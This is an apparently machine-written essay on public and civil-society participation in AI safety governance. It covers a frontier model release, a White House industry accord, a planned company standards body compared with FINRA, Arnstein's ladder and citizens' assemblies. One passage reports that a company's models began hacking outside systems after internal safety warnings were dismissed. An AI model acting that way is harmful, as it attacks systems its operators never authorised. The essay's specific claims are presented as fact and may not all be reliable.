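# Public Participation and Civil Society in AI Safety Governance, Including Climate and Anti-Poverty Organisations

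## Who decides about AI risk, and who asks to be heard

AI safety governance consists of the laws, technical standards, company rules and official practices used to decide how much risk to accept from artificial intelligence. Companies, governments and technical experts make most of these decisions. Public participation means people who hold no office or relevant job helping to make or shape a decision. Environmental campaigns, anti-poverty charities, trade unions, advocates of choosing citizens by lottery and movements that want to halt AI development have all asked for more public participation, for different reasons and in different ways.

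On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can attack computer networks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with it, rates Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, a level that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours. The browser version it attacked turned out to lack some protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

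OpenAI itself decided to launch Astra. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. Management concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company reserved the strongest hacking features for a small group of testers. Outside organisations also tested the model. Irregular, a security laboratory, measured how well Astra could attack, and four private firms tried to defeat its safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, examined what the model knew about pathogens. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the evaluator Apollo Research examined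 whether it behaved as OpenAI intended.

The procedure gave no vote to the hospitals, water companies and small businesses whose networks such a model could attack, to their customers, or to any union, consumer body, environmental group or anti-poverty charity. SecureBio is a civil society organisation by most definitions, but its job was to measure the model, not to help decide whether the risk was worth taking, which is partly a matter of values. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes the remark and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that trade.

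Governments took part in several AI model releases during 2026, without any settled rule about how. On June 12 the US government issued an export control order, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two most advanced models for all users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI shared the names of customers and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Critics complained that there were no published criteria and no appeal. When the limits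 ended in July, a White House official said that no clearance was necessary and that the administration had given none, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

Official testers are in no stronger position. The British institute that examined Astra could do so because OpenAI let it. Anthropic declined to give the same institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). In the United States, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was nominally an independent division, but by November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

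### Two senses of "safety"

Much of the argument about who should decide depends on what "safety" covers. In the narrow sense, it covers catastrophic risk (mass death, permanent loss of human control, human extinction) and models that behave in unintended ways. Technical AI safety research deals with safety in this sense, trying to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure and limit the harm they can do. OpenAI's framework follows the narrow sense fairly closely. The company tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking ability and AI's capacity to improve itself. Its planning scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

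In the broad sense, AI safety covers any serious harm from AI, including environmental and economic harm. *AI Governance* (2025), a report on civil society by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, lists harms of this kind: discrimination, surveillance, and damage to young people's mental health and to the environment. One of its examples is the Dutch tax authority, whose fraud detection system ended up discriminating against the people it checked.

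The line between catastrophic risk and other harms is blurred. OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with users under 18, which few people would call catastrophic risk. But the system card has no chapter on electricity, emissions or jobs. Irregular and the British institute are the right people to ask whether Astra will help somebody break into a power station. A security laboratory has no special standing on who pays for the electricity Astra uses, while a tenants' association might have some. Whether attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other is a separate dispute.

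Outside groups' influence also depends on where a decision is made. Renaissance Numérique lists domestic laws, international agreements, ethical codes, technical standards, contracts and licences, companies' internal rules, and events such as the AI summits. Events are usually the most open to outside groups, but they bind nobody. Company rules, under which Astra was released, and American executive orders have real force, but their makers often consult no outside group.

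### The organisations that want a say

A civil society organisation is a non-profit body outside the state that acts for a cause or a membership. Renaissance Numérique uses the wider term "civil society" to include academics, whistleblowers and unorganised individuals as well. *Civil Society and AI*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes several roles for these organisations: watching companies and governments, speaking up for people whom officials overlook, building AI applications for the common good, and mediating between opposed camps. To understand who gets heard, it is more useful to sort these organisations by what brought them to AI.

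Digital rights groups took up AI early, through their work on surveillance, discrimination and free expression. They include AlgorithmWatch in Germany, the Internet Freedom Foundation in India and the network European Digital Rights. In November 2021, AlgorithmWatch helped lead 119 organisations in calling on the European Union to build its AI Act around fundamental rights.

Climate and environmental groups such as Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Sierra Club get involved in AI governance mostly because of data centres and the power and water they use. Some of their work is technical, such as EcoLogits, a tool built by the French association GenAI Impact that tracks the energy use and environmental impact of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

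Anti-poverty and development organisations such as Oxfam, ActionAid and, in Britain, the Child Poverty Action Group become involved in AI issues through automated decisions about benefits, or through the gap between the countries that build AI and the countries that receive it. Unlike most charities, unions and consumer bodies such as the AFL-CIO in the United States, the Trades Union Congress in Britain and the European consumer federation BEUC have members or affiliates with a direct material interest, and can say how many they have.

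The last group consists of organisations founded to address AI risk itself, such as the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI and ControlAI. Their concerns are the closest to those of technical safety researchers. Some of them do such research themselves, while PauseAI is a protest movement that wants the most advanced AI development to stop.

Campaigns bring together groups from different parts of these categories. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI in 2020, its fellow plaintiffs included an alliance against sexual exploitation, a Latina women's organisation and an Illinois public interest group.

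Most civil society organisations, though, are not asking for anything yet. In a survey in *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, by CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of such organisations, only 17 percent of respondents said that their organisation tries to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work. Respondents blamed a shortage of money, a shortage of staff who understand the technology, and secrecy, with 45 percent complaining that organisations do not disclose when and how they use AI. Respondents from poorer countries added that travel costs and visas keep them away from international meetings. The organisations that do take part are therefore likely to be richer and more specialised, and the silence of the rest is weak evidence that they do not care.

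### The public, its spokesmen and the "stakeholders"

Official documents tend not to distinguish between the public, the organised groups that claim to speak for it, and "stakeholders", meaning anyone with an interest in the outcome, including companies. A dispute in Washington in September 2026 shows the differences. In June, President Trump had ordered agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which AI companies would show the government powerful models before release. The White House did not publish the result. The companies that had read it were the big ones, and the preview had largely left out open-source developers (who publish their models for anyone to use), as Stan (2026) complained in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the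 left and the right then wrote to ask for publication.

The White House could fairly have claimed to have consulted stakeholders, but it had not consulted civil society in a way that satisfied the letter's signatories, and the public could not know what was in the document. The signatories' coalition spans left and right, which makes it harder to dismiss as partisan, but nobody chose it to represent the public. The public at large can express its views through elections and opinion polls. Austin cites a poll in which 57 percent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 percent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards are in place.

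The same confusion over terms occurs in Europe. *Civil society perspectives on AI in the EU*, from the Welsh research institute WISERD, analyses 400 position papers submitted to what the European Commission called an "open public consultation" on AI. The papers came from governments, public agencies, non-governmental organisations and businesses.

### Arnstein's ladder

Being heard is also a matter of degree. The usual scale comes from Sherry Arnstein, who had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, an American programme to renew poor neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defines participation as the power that lets people outside the political and economic process share in deciding how officials set goals, spend taxes and run programmes. The ladder has eight rungs.

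1. Manipulation. Officials seat people on powerless advisory committees in order to "educate" them or win their support.
2. Therapy. Officials treat people's powerlessness as a defect in the people and set about curing it.
3. Informing. Officials tell people about their rights and options and provide no channel for a reply.
4. Consultation. Officials collect opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, and promise nothing about using them.
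5. Placation. A few hand-picked citizens get seats and may advise, while officials keep the right to decide.
6. Partnership. Citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone.
7. Delegated power. Citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular programme.
8. Citizen control. Citizens run the programme or institution, its policy and its management.

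Arnstein's ladder of participation classes manipulation and therapy as non-participation, the three rungs from informing to placation as tokenism, and only the top three as citizen power. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to hold up any plan until the city had settled its objections. In New Haven, residents held a majority, with eleven of twenty-one seats. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to share it.

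The Astra system card is a good example of what Arnstein called informing. It is long, and OpenAI is often frank in it about weaknesses, but the company published it on launch day, when nobody outside could use it to affect the decision. Arnstein warned about information that comes late in the planning. The White House framework was unpublished, so it had not reached even the level of informing.

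Consultation is the most common form of participation. The European AI Office, which oversees the most general AI models under the AI Act, has asked for comments on trustworthy general-purpose AI. Renaissance Numérique points out that consultation questionnaires can run to dozens of pages and that respondents seldom learn how their answers were used. Opinion polls are also a form of consultation, and Arnstein distrusted them. Survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. They might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was a possibility. The 63 percent who want a pause in AI development may have a firm view, but a poll cannot show which alternatives they considered.

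Shared power is rarer. Non-governmental organisations can vote in some of the bodies that write technical standards. This is a modest form of partnership, though they may have had little influence over what came up for a vote. No community organisation controls the release of a frontier model, so examples of citizen control come from outside frontier AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that its community supplied, and it decides who may use the data.

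Arnstein called her ladder of citizen participation a simplification and said that the real world might need 150 rungs. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and the same practice can belong on different rungs depending on the motive behind it. Participation also varies between stages of the same decision. According to Renaissance Numérique, outside groups have the most room to participate when an issue is getting on to the agenda and when officials review the results, and the least when the decision is approved.

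Applying the ladder to AI raises two further difficulties. The residents of one Philadelphia district were a definite group who would live with the result, but a model that can attack networks everywhere could affect people anywhere, so it is unclear whose control would count as citizen control. The ladder also ranks arrangements only by how much power citizens hold, so a high rung does not guarantee a sound decision about a dangerous model. Some people in 1969 objected that elected councils already represented everybody. Arnstein responded with the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant in New York, a district of 450,000 people that needed a lawsuit to get its first member of Congress.

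Some people would leave decisions about AI risk to experts, companies and elected governments, while others would give some of them to citizens chosen by lottery. Climate and environmental organisations, and anti-poverty and development organisations, want the harms and the people they know best to be represented in these decisions. Public campaigns want to apply enough outside pressure to slow or halt advanced AI. These groups disagree on four questions: whether present harms and catastrophic risks compete for attention, whether members of the public can judge such risks, whether public participation changes what the powerful decide, and whom civil society organisations represent.

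## The case for leaving risk decisions to experts, companies and elected governments

There is a good argument for leaving decisions about AI risk with the specialists, companies and elected governments that make most of them now, though its supporters seldom state it in full. A strong version has five premises.

1. The questions are technical. Whether a model can break into a power station, and whether its safeguards will prevent that, depends on tests that few people can run or interpret.
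2. Some of the evidence is secret or dangerous to publish. A complete account of how a model attacks a network would help attackers, and part of what governments know about attackers comes from intelligence agencies.
3. Models change faster than consultations run. A public inquiry into one model might report after the developer had replaced it.
4. Elected governments already represent the public. They can regulate AI companies, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. Nobody can vote out a charity.
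5. Organised groups can block benefits that most people want. A better medicine helps millions of people who never attend a hearing, while the few who expect to lose by a project have every reason to attend.

On this view, specialists should measure the risks, companies should manage them, and elected governments should step in where companies fail. Everyone else can influence these decisions by voting in elections and doesn't need a separate role in making them.

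This argument depends on secrecy, urgency and technical difficulty occurring together. Officials could deal with secrecy alone by closing hearings to the public, and with urgency alone by shortening them. But an ordinary participant can do little in a hearing that is closed, short and highly technical.

### The White House Accord

The United States came close to putting this view into practice on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now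 part of SpaceX. They promised internal safety controls, an internal team to monitor safety, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though its text leaves room for Congress to turn the promises into law later. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

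The promises had no dates until December 3, when the companies met officials and agreed on some. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work, so a company could meet every deadline before an auditor had checked a single control. Each company also writes its own minimum standards, because they are internal.

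The government deals with the companies through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. The president can overrule all of them. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force adopted its charter in mid-October, which started a 120-day clock. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and the control of models and accountability for them. These topics cover safety in the narrow sense and leave out electricity bills, jobs and wrongful benefit decisions.

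Ferguson also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers. Austin objects to this double role. The accord appears to let rival companies meet to agree on safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid, but the administration can still threaten antitrust action against any cooperation it dislikes. Austin also recounts that Trump had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. An elected leader could therefore overrule the companies, in this case to make them go faster.

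### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

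SAFA would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said how it would enforce any of this, as Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They also have not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's testing centre, which some members of the working group think has too few resources.

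Its leadership is also undecided. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary by 李 of The Information's reporting, has the most detailed list of candidates. The working group has discussed senior posts for Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser; and David Friedberg, an investor. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the Commerce Department's centre. The companies had not yet approached some of these people. Nobody on the list comes from a union, a consumer body, or an organisation that works on climate or poverty.

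The companies did not start out trying to avoid government oversight. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the administration was weighing its own independent regulator that month. White House staff drafted an executive order, but Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed the idea and the draft stalled. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything further.

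### The comparison with FINRA

Both Hassabis's proposal and the plan for SAFA take the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, nonprofit body that regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by fees and fines from the firms it oversees. Almost every firm that sells securities to the American public has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can bar people from the trade. The model appeals for AI because such a body can hire people who know the industry, pay them properly and change its rules faster than Congress can change a law.

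However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, has to approve most of FINRA's rules, can amend them, and hears appeals against FINRA's penalties. A firm that loses its appeal can go to court. Austin objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent.

| Body | What it does | Who sits on it | Who can overrule it |
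|---|---|---|---|
| Board committees under the accord | Evaluate reports from internal and outside auditors | Each company's own directors | The company's full board |
| Super Intelligence Force | Deals with the companies and commissions advice on risk | Administration officials | The president |
| SAFA (planned) | Sets standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Undecided | No public body |
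| FINRA | Writes and enforces rules for brokers | More public than industry members | The SEC, then the courts |

The lack of a supervisor is the main difference between SAFA and FINRA, but membership matters too. A broker cannot opt out of FINRA and stay in business. SAFA's planners expect to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, and SAFA itself would decide which models count as "frontier". Some people in the industry fear instead that its standards would become a barrier to smaller competitors. FINRA also learns from a steady flow of complaints about ordinary misconduct, while a body concerned with catastrophic risk has to get its rules right with few or no catastrophes to learn from.

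SAFA could not simply copy FINRA's powers, because American courts allow private bodies to exercise government power only under public supervision. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, that asks whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional. A voluntary SAFA avoids this problem because it uses no government power, but for the same reason it cannot force anyone to comply.

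A defender of SAFA would say that an unsupervised body is better than none, especially since the companies asked for a supervisor and did not get one. Common rules for reporting incidents would be useful whoever wrote them. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators but denies that they can replace public oversight. Yet public oversight guarantees little by itself. FINRA and the SEC both examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and missed the fraud.

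Another route is through stock exchange listing rules. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC, including a yearly independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). This is a small step, since the rules would apply only to companies listed on that exchange. But a public regulator will examine the proposal, and investors and the public would be able to read the resulting reports.

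### Questions of fact and questions of acceptable risk

The premise that decisions about AI risk are technical is partly right. Experts can settle many of the factual questions, such as what a model can do, how often its safeguards fail and how much damage would follow. But expertise does little to settle what risk is acceptable, which includes whether the danger is worth running, who should bear it and who may consent on their behalf.

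Older industries show the difference. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in 1,000 yearly risk of death as about the most a worker should face, and one in 10,000 as the most an industrial plant should impose on a member of the public. Engineers can estimate both risks, but they can't measure how much stricter the public's limit should be. The tenfold difference reflects a judgement about people who did not choose the danger and are not paid to face it. The commitments under the accord contain no such limit for workers or anybody else.

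Suppose, as an invented example, that every tester agreed that releasing a certain model would carry a one in 500 chance of cutting off a region's water for a week and would greatly improve hospitals' computer security. A resident of the region could still reasonably ask why the company that profits from the release should decide whether to run the risk. AI companies have a great deal at stake in the answer. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The gains in value would go to shareholders, although everyone would bear the risks.

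If people who misunderstand a risk will weigh it badly, that is a reason to inform whoever decides, but it does not show that those who supply the information should also decide. Whether lay people can learn enough is a question of evidence.

The two kinds of question cannot be fully separated. Choosing what to test for, how much evidence is enough, and whether doubt should count for or against a release involves values as well as knowledge. Catastrophic risks also lack a long record of past events from which to calculate a frequency, so an expert's probability is partly a personal judgement. This weakens the experts' authority, but it also makes the job harder for anyone who might replace them.

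In the paper's abstract, Frazier argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting frontier risks or judging whether companies' safeguards are adequate. If so, the questions are indeed very technical, but this also weakens the case for relying on elected governments, which may be unable to tell when a company has failed and so are poorly placed to step in.

### Secrecy and speed

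Some secrecy is plainly justified. Nobody should publish a working attack on a browser before its makers have fixed the flaw. But a company or government that may withhold dangerous details can also withhold embarrassing ones. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The public could have learned of the employees' warnings without learning how to carry out an attack.

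Outsiders cannot reliably separate dangerous details from embarrassing ones, so somebody independent with access to them should do it. Legislators on intelligence committees see secret material, and courts can hear sensitive evidence in closed session. A few civil society representatives could work under similar rules. That would be participation by a small vetted group rather than an open debate, and the rest of the public would have to trust them.

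The argument from speed is stronger for some decisions than for others. A company that discovers a model attacking real systems should act within hours, which leaves no time for consultation. Most of the decisions in the accord are slower. The first deadline is 93 days after the signing, and the task force has 120 days for its work. A public consultation could fit into either period. The public could also help set standing rules, such as how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to withhold it, and leave specialists to apply them to each model.

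Standing rules become outdated. A limit written for models that assist a human hacker may be of little use for a model that hacks on its own, and if revision is slow, people could be relying on a rule that no longer protects them. This is a reason to revise the rules on a fixed schedule, and it applies equally to the rules that companies write for themselves.

### Elections and vetoes

The case for leaving decisions to elected governments is stronger than critics of the accord sometimes acknowledge. Unlike the organisations asking for a seat, Trump won an election. A government may also decline to regulate because it thinks the benefits are worth the risk, and voters who disagree can vote against it. Polls show that majorities support regulation, but voters who want it may care more about prices or immigration.

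But one vote has to cover every issue, so an election result is weak evidence of what voters think about AI safety. Congress never voted on the accord, though the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, attended the White House meeting. People outside the United States have no vote, even though a model released there can attack networks anywhere. On September 22, according to Stan, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. Their governments can regulate what companies sell within their borders, but they have no say over a release in California.

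The fear of vetoes has a real basis. Rugaber and colleagues report that building data centres has provoked local opposition from both left and right. Trump still wants rapid expansion and has promised that the companies will contribute to the places where they build, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If every district refused, people who would never have lived near a data centre might lose services they value. Residents can reply that these people would get the services without the noise or the higher bills.

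Other interests are organised too, however, and some are better organised than campaign groups. In the clearest veto of 2026, two chief executives from the industry helped to stop the draft order for a public regulator. Giving more groups the power to block decisions could make things worse, particularly if it is unclear whom they represent. But most campaign groups ask for much less than that power, and some requests would block nothing. For example, the left-right coalition that wrote to the White House in September wanted to read the government's framework for reviewing new models.

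## The case for citizens chosen by lottery

Deliberative democrats believe that political decisions should come from informed discussion among the people affected. They can accept that specialists should measure the risks of AI, but they deny that specialists, companies or officials should decide alone how much risk to accept. Their usual alternative is a citizens' assembly, in which residents chosen by lottery to mirror the population hear evidence, question experts, discuss what they have heard and make recommendations. Political theorists call selection by lottery "sortition".

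Deliberative democrats think that the people who would bear a risk have the strongest claim to decide whether it is acceptable, since expertise cannot settle that question. If an AI model can attack networks anywhere, nearly everyone bears the risk, but they cannot all spend several weekends studying the evidence. A smaller group has to study it and decide for them, so it matters a lot how that group is chosen.

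Nobody can lobby the members of a citizens' assembly before the lottery, because nobody knows who they will be. They serve for only a few weekends, whereas a company can lobby the same elected official for years. They also don't have to raise campaign money or worry about keeping a seat, as elected officials do. Open consultations are another alternative to elections, but they attract people with spare time or a direct interest.

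This protection covers only the choice of members. A company can still lobby the officials who set the question, offer its own staff as expert witnesses, or lobby the government that receives the report. Voters also cannot remove a member who does the job badly. Supporters of assemblies usually reply that the members only recommend and that elected officials still decide. That is a fair answer on accountability, but it leaves the final decision with officials whom companies already know how to lobby.

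A sample of citizens also cannot consent on everyone's behalf. If 80 of 100 members would accept a risk to their region's water supply, a resident who was not invited has still not agreed to it. However, that resident does learn that people in similar circumstances heard the case and thought the trade-off fair, which a company's own decision to release the model would not show.

### How an assembly works

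Snohomish County, in Washington State, held an assembly on AI over three weekends in the spring of 2026, apparently the first in the United States. The fullest account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by the public radio station KNKX. KNKX was also involved in the assembly. Its reporting on local officials' use of ChatGPT had helped to prompt it, and its reporter spoke to the members.

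The first step is to set the question, which the council or government that will receive the report usually does. Snohomish County asked how it should use AI in its own services. A question this narrow leads to recommendations that the county can carry out, but it also excludes other topics. Jessica Rhodes, a member who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, complained that the facilitators kept steering the group back to the county's question. Jillian Youngblood, whose nonprofit Civic Genius ran the sessions, said the sessions had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually accepted them as an appendix to the report.

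Whoever sets the question therefore has a good deal of power over the answer. A California bill, AB 2103, would have two legislative leaders and the secretary of government operations choose the topics for the state's public deliberations, and would bar outside funders from choosing them, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The Snohomish organisers then sent letters to thousands of residents and, from those who replied, selected a group that matched the county's population. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a page from one of the project's supporters, gives the group's size as 40, but KNKX counted 29. The organisers paid each member $500 and provided childcare so that people with jobs and young children could come. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator who used to collect residents' comments on planning for the city of Edmonds, said that older, retired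 homeowners are often overrepresented in ordinary consultations.

Members next hear evidence, which should come from speakers who disagree. In Snohomish, the speakers included law and computing professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. No county employee spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they could not question the people they were writing rules for, and a councilmember who had sponsored the project agreed.

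Discussion takes place mostly in small groups, with facilitators who make sure everyone gets to speak. The Snohomish facilitators also had members act out scenes. In one, a caller reporting a heart attack struggled with an AI phone operator that failed to recognise the emergency. The scenes were meant to help members see other people's points of view, but a scene like this is hardly neutral evidence about emergency software. In Snohomish, humans still answer the calls, and the AI tool only helps them decide what to ask.

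The members then voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80 percent support to pass. Thirty-five passed. Several dozen more won between 50 and 80 percent and went into the report as having "broad support". A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace whole departments got 79 percent, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

Finally, the members present their report, and the authority replies. In the strongest version, the authority promises before the assembly meets that it will answer every recommendation by a fixed date and give its reasons for rejecting any. Snohomish councilmembers promised only to take the report seriously and consider adopting its recommendations into law, and some assembly members left wary of that commitment.

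### Drawing 100 names from 600 volunteers

Few people answer the letters, and those who do are not typical. Suppose organisers send 20,000 letters and 600 people volunteer. Of these, 360 have degrees, though degree-holders make up only 35 percent of the population. A simple draw of 100 names would give every volunteer the same chance, about 17 percent, but would seat about 60 graduates. To match the population, organisers instead draw 35 names from the 360 graduates and 65 from the 240 other volunteers. Statisticians call this stratified selection. A graduate who volunteers now has about a 10 percent chance of being chosen, and a non-graduate about 27 percent.

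These unequal odds make up for the higher rate at which graduates volunteered. If the letters matched the population, 7,000 went to graduates and 13,000 to everyone else, and about 5 percent of the graduates volunteered, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the others. On those figures, with 35 seats going to graduates and 65 to non-graduates, everyone who was sent a letter had the same one in 200 chance of a seat when the letters went out.

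Part of the appeal of a lottery is that everyone willing to serve has an equal chance, but here some volunteers have nearly three times the chance of others. Graduates also have a reason to lie, since leaving their degree off the form nearly triples their chance of being chosen. And the 240 non-graduates who volunteered stand in for 13,000 people, more than 98 percent of whom did not reply. If the 240 volunteered because AI already worried or excited them, an education quota will not correct for that. Organisers can add a quota for attitudes to AI, but each extra quota tends to make volunteers' chances more unequal.

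When a panel of 100 people must meet quotas for age, sex, region and education all at once, relatively few combinations of volunteers will fit, and a volunteer with the wrong mix of traits can have almost no chance of being chosen. Older methods filled the seats one after another and did not control each volunteer's overall chance. Flanigan, Gölz, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, designed an algorithm that does. It searches for panels that meet every quota and gives each panel a probability, adjusting the probabilities to make the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible. It then does the same for the next lowest chance, and so on, before drawing a panel at random using those probabilities.

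Suppose a panel of two must have one graduate and one non-graduate, and one member under 40 and one over 40. The volunteers are four graduates, three of them under 40, and two non-graduates, one of them under 40. If the organisers toss a coin to choose the non-graduate and then draw a graduate from the other age group, each young graduate has a one in six chance of a seat. The algorithm would pick the older non-graduate three times out of four, because the three young graduates can only be seated with that person. Each young graduate's chance would rise to one in four, and no volunteer's chance would be lower than that.

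Flanigan and colleagues tested their method on data from ten real assemblies and found it substantially fairer than the older one. Organisers had already used it to select more than 40 assemblies. But no algorithm can remove the inequality that the quotas impose. With exactly 35 seats for 360 graduates, the average graduate's chance is 9.7 percent whichever algorithm is used. If the organisers loosened the quota and seated 40 graduates, the chances would be about 11 percent for graduates and 25 percent for the rest, but the assembly would match the population slightly less closely.

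### Recent assemblies and forums on AI

Snohomish is the only one of three recent American exercises that followed the assembly model closely. Its members recommended that humans always make the county's final decisions, that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and that residents have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. But the assembly had only 29 members, and nearly one in four random draws of that size would miss a minority making up 5 percent of the county unless the organisers had set a quota for it.

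Utah Common Ground, a pilot run by a coalition of nonprofits, holds open meetings online and in a public library. The Daily Universe's *Utah Common Ground leads public forums on AI policy making* reports that Catherine Eslinger, one of the organisers, described it as an adaptation of citizens' assemblies, which can be costly. Eslinger hopes that small cities and counties will copy it. In the project's online poll, 93 percent of respondents supported stronger precautions for young people using AI, and 90 percent wanted protections for workers whose jobs automation threatens. Respondents chose to take part rather than being selected by lottery, so their views may differ from those of Utah's population as a whole.

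Engaged California is a state programme that combines open participation with a selected group. The first of its two earlier pilots, on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, led to 19 recommendations. In theNext, on government efficiency, more than 1,450 state employees offered over 2,500 ideas. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the AI round in May. Any resident could sign up, describe how AI was affecting their work and suggest what the state should do. A smaller group would then discuss the suggestions in live forums later in the summer. The state planned for this group to reflect the workforce, so it would include few or no retired people. If its members come only from those who signed up, it will also over-represent people who already follow the subject.

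| Exercise | Who takes part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snohomish County | 29 residents selected to match the population | How should the county government use AI? | 35 recommendations to the county council |
| Utah Common Ground | Anyone who attends or answers the online poll | How will AI affect local communities? | Points of agreement, but no policy decisions |
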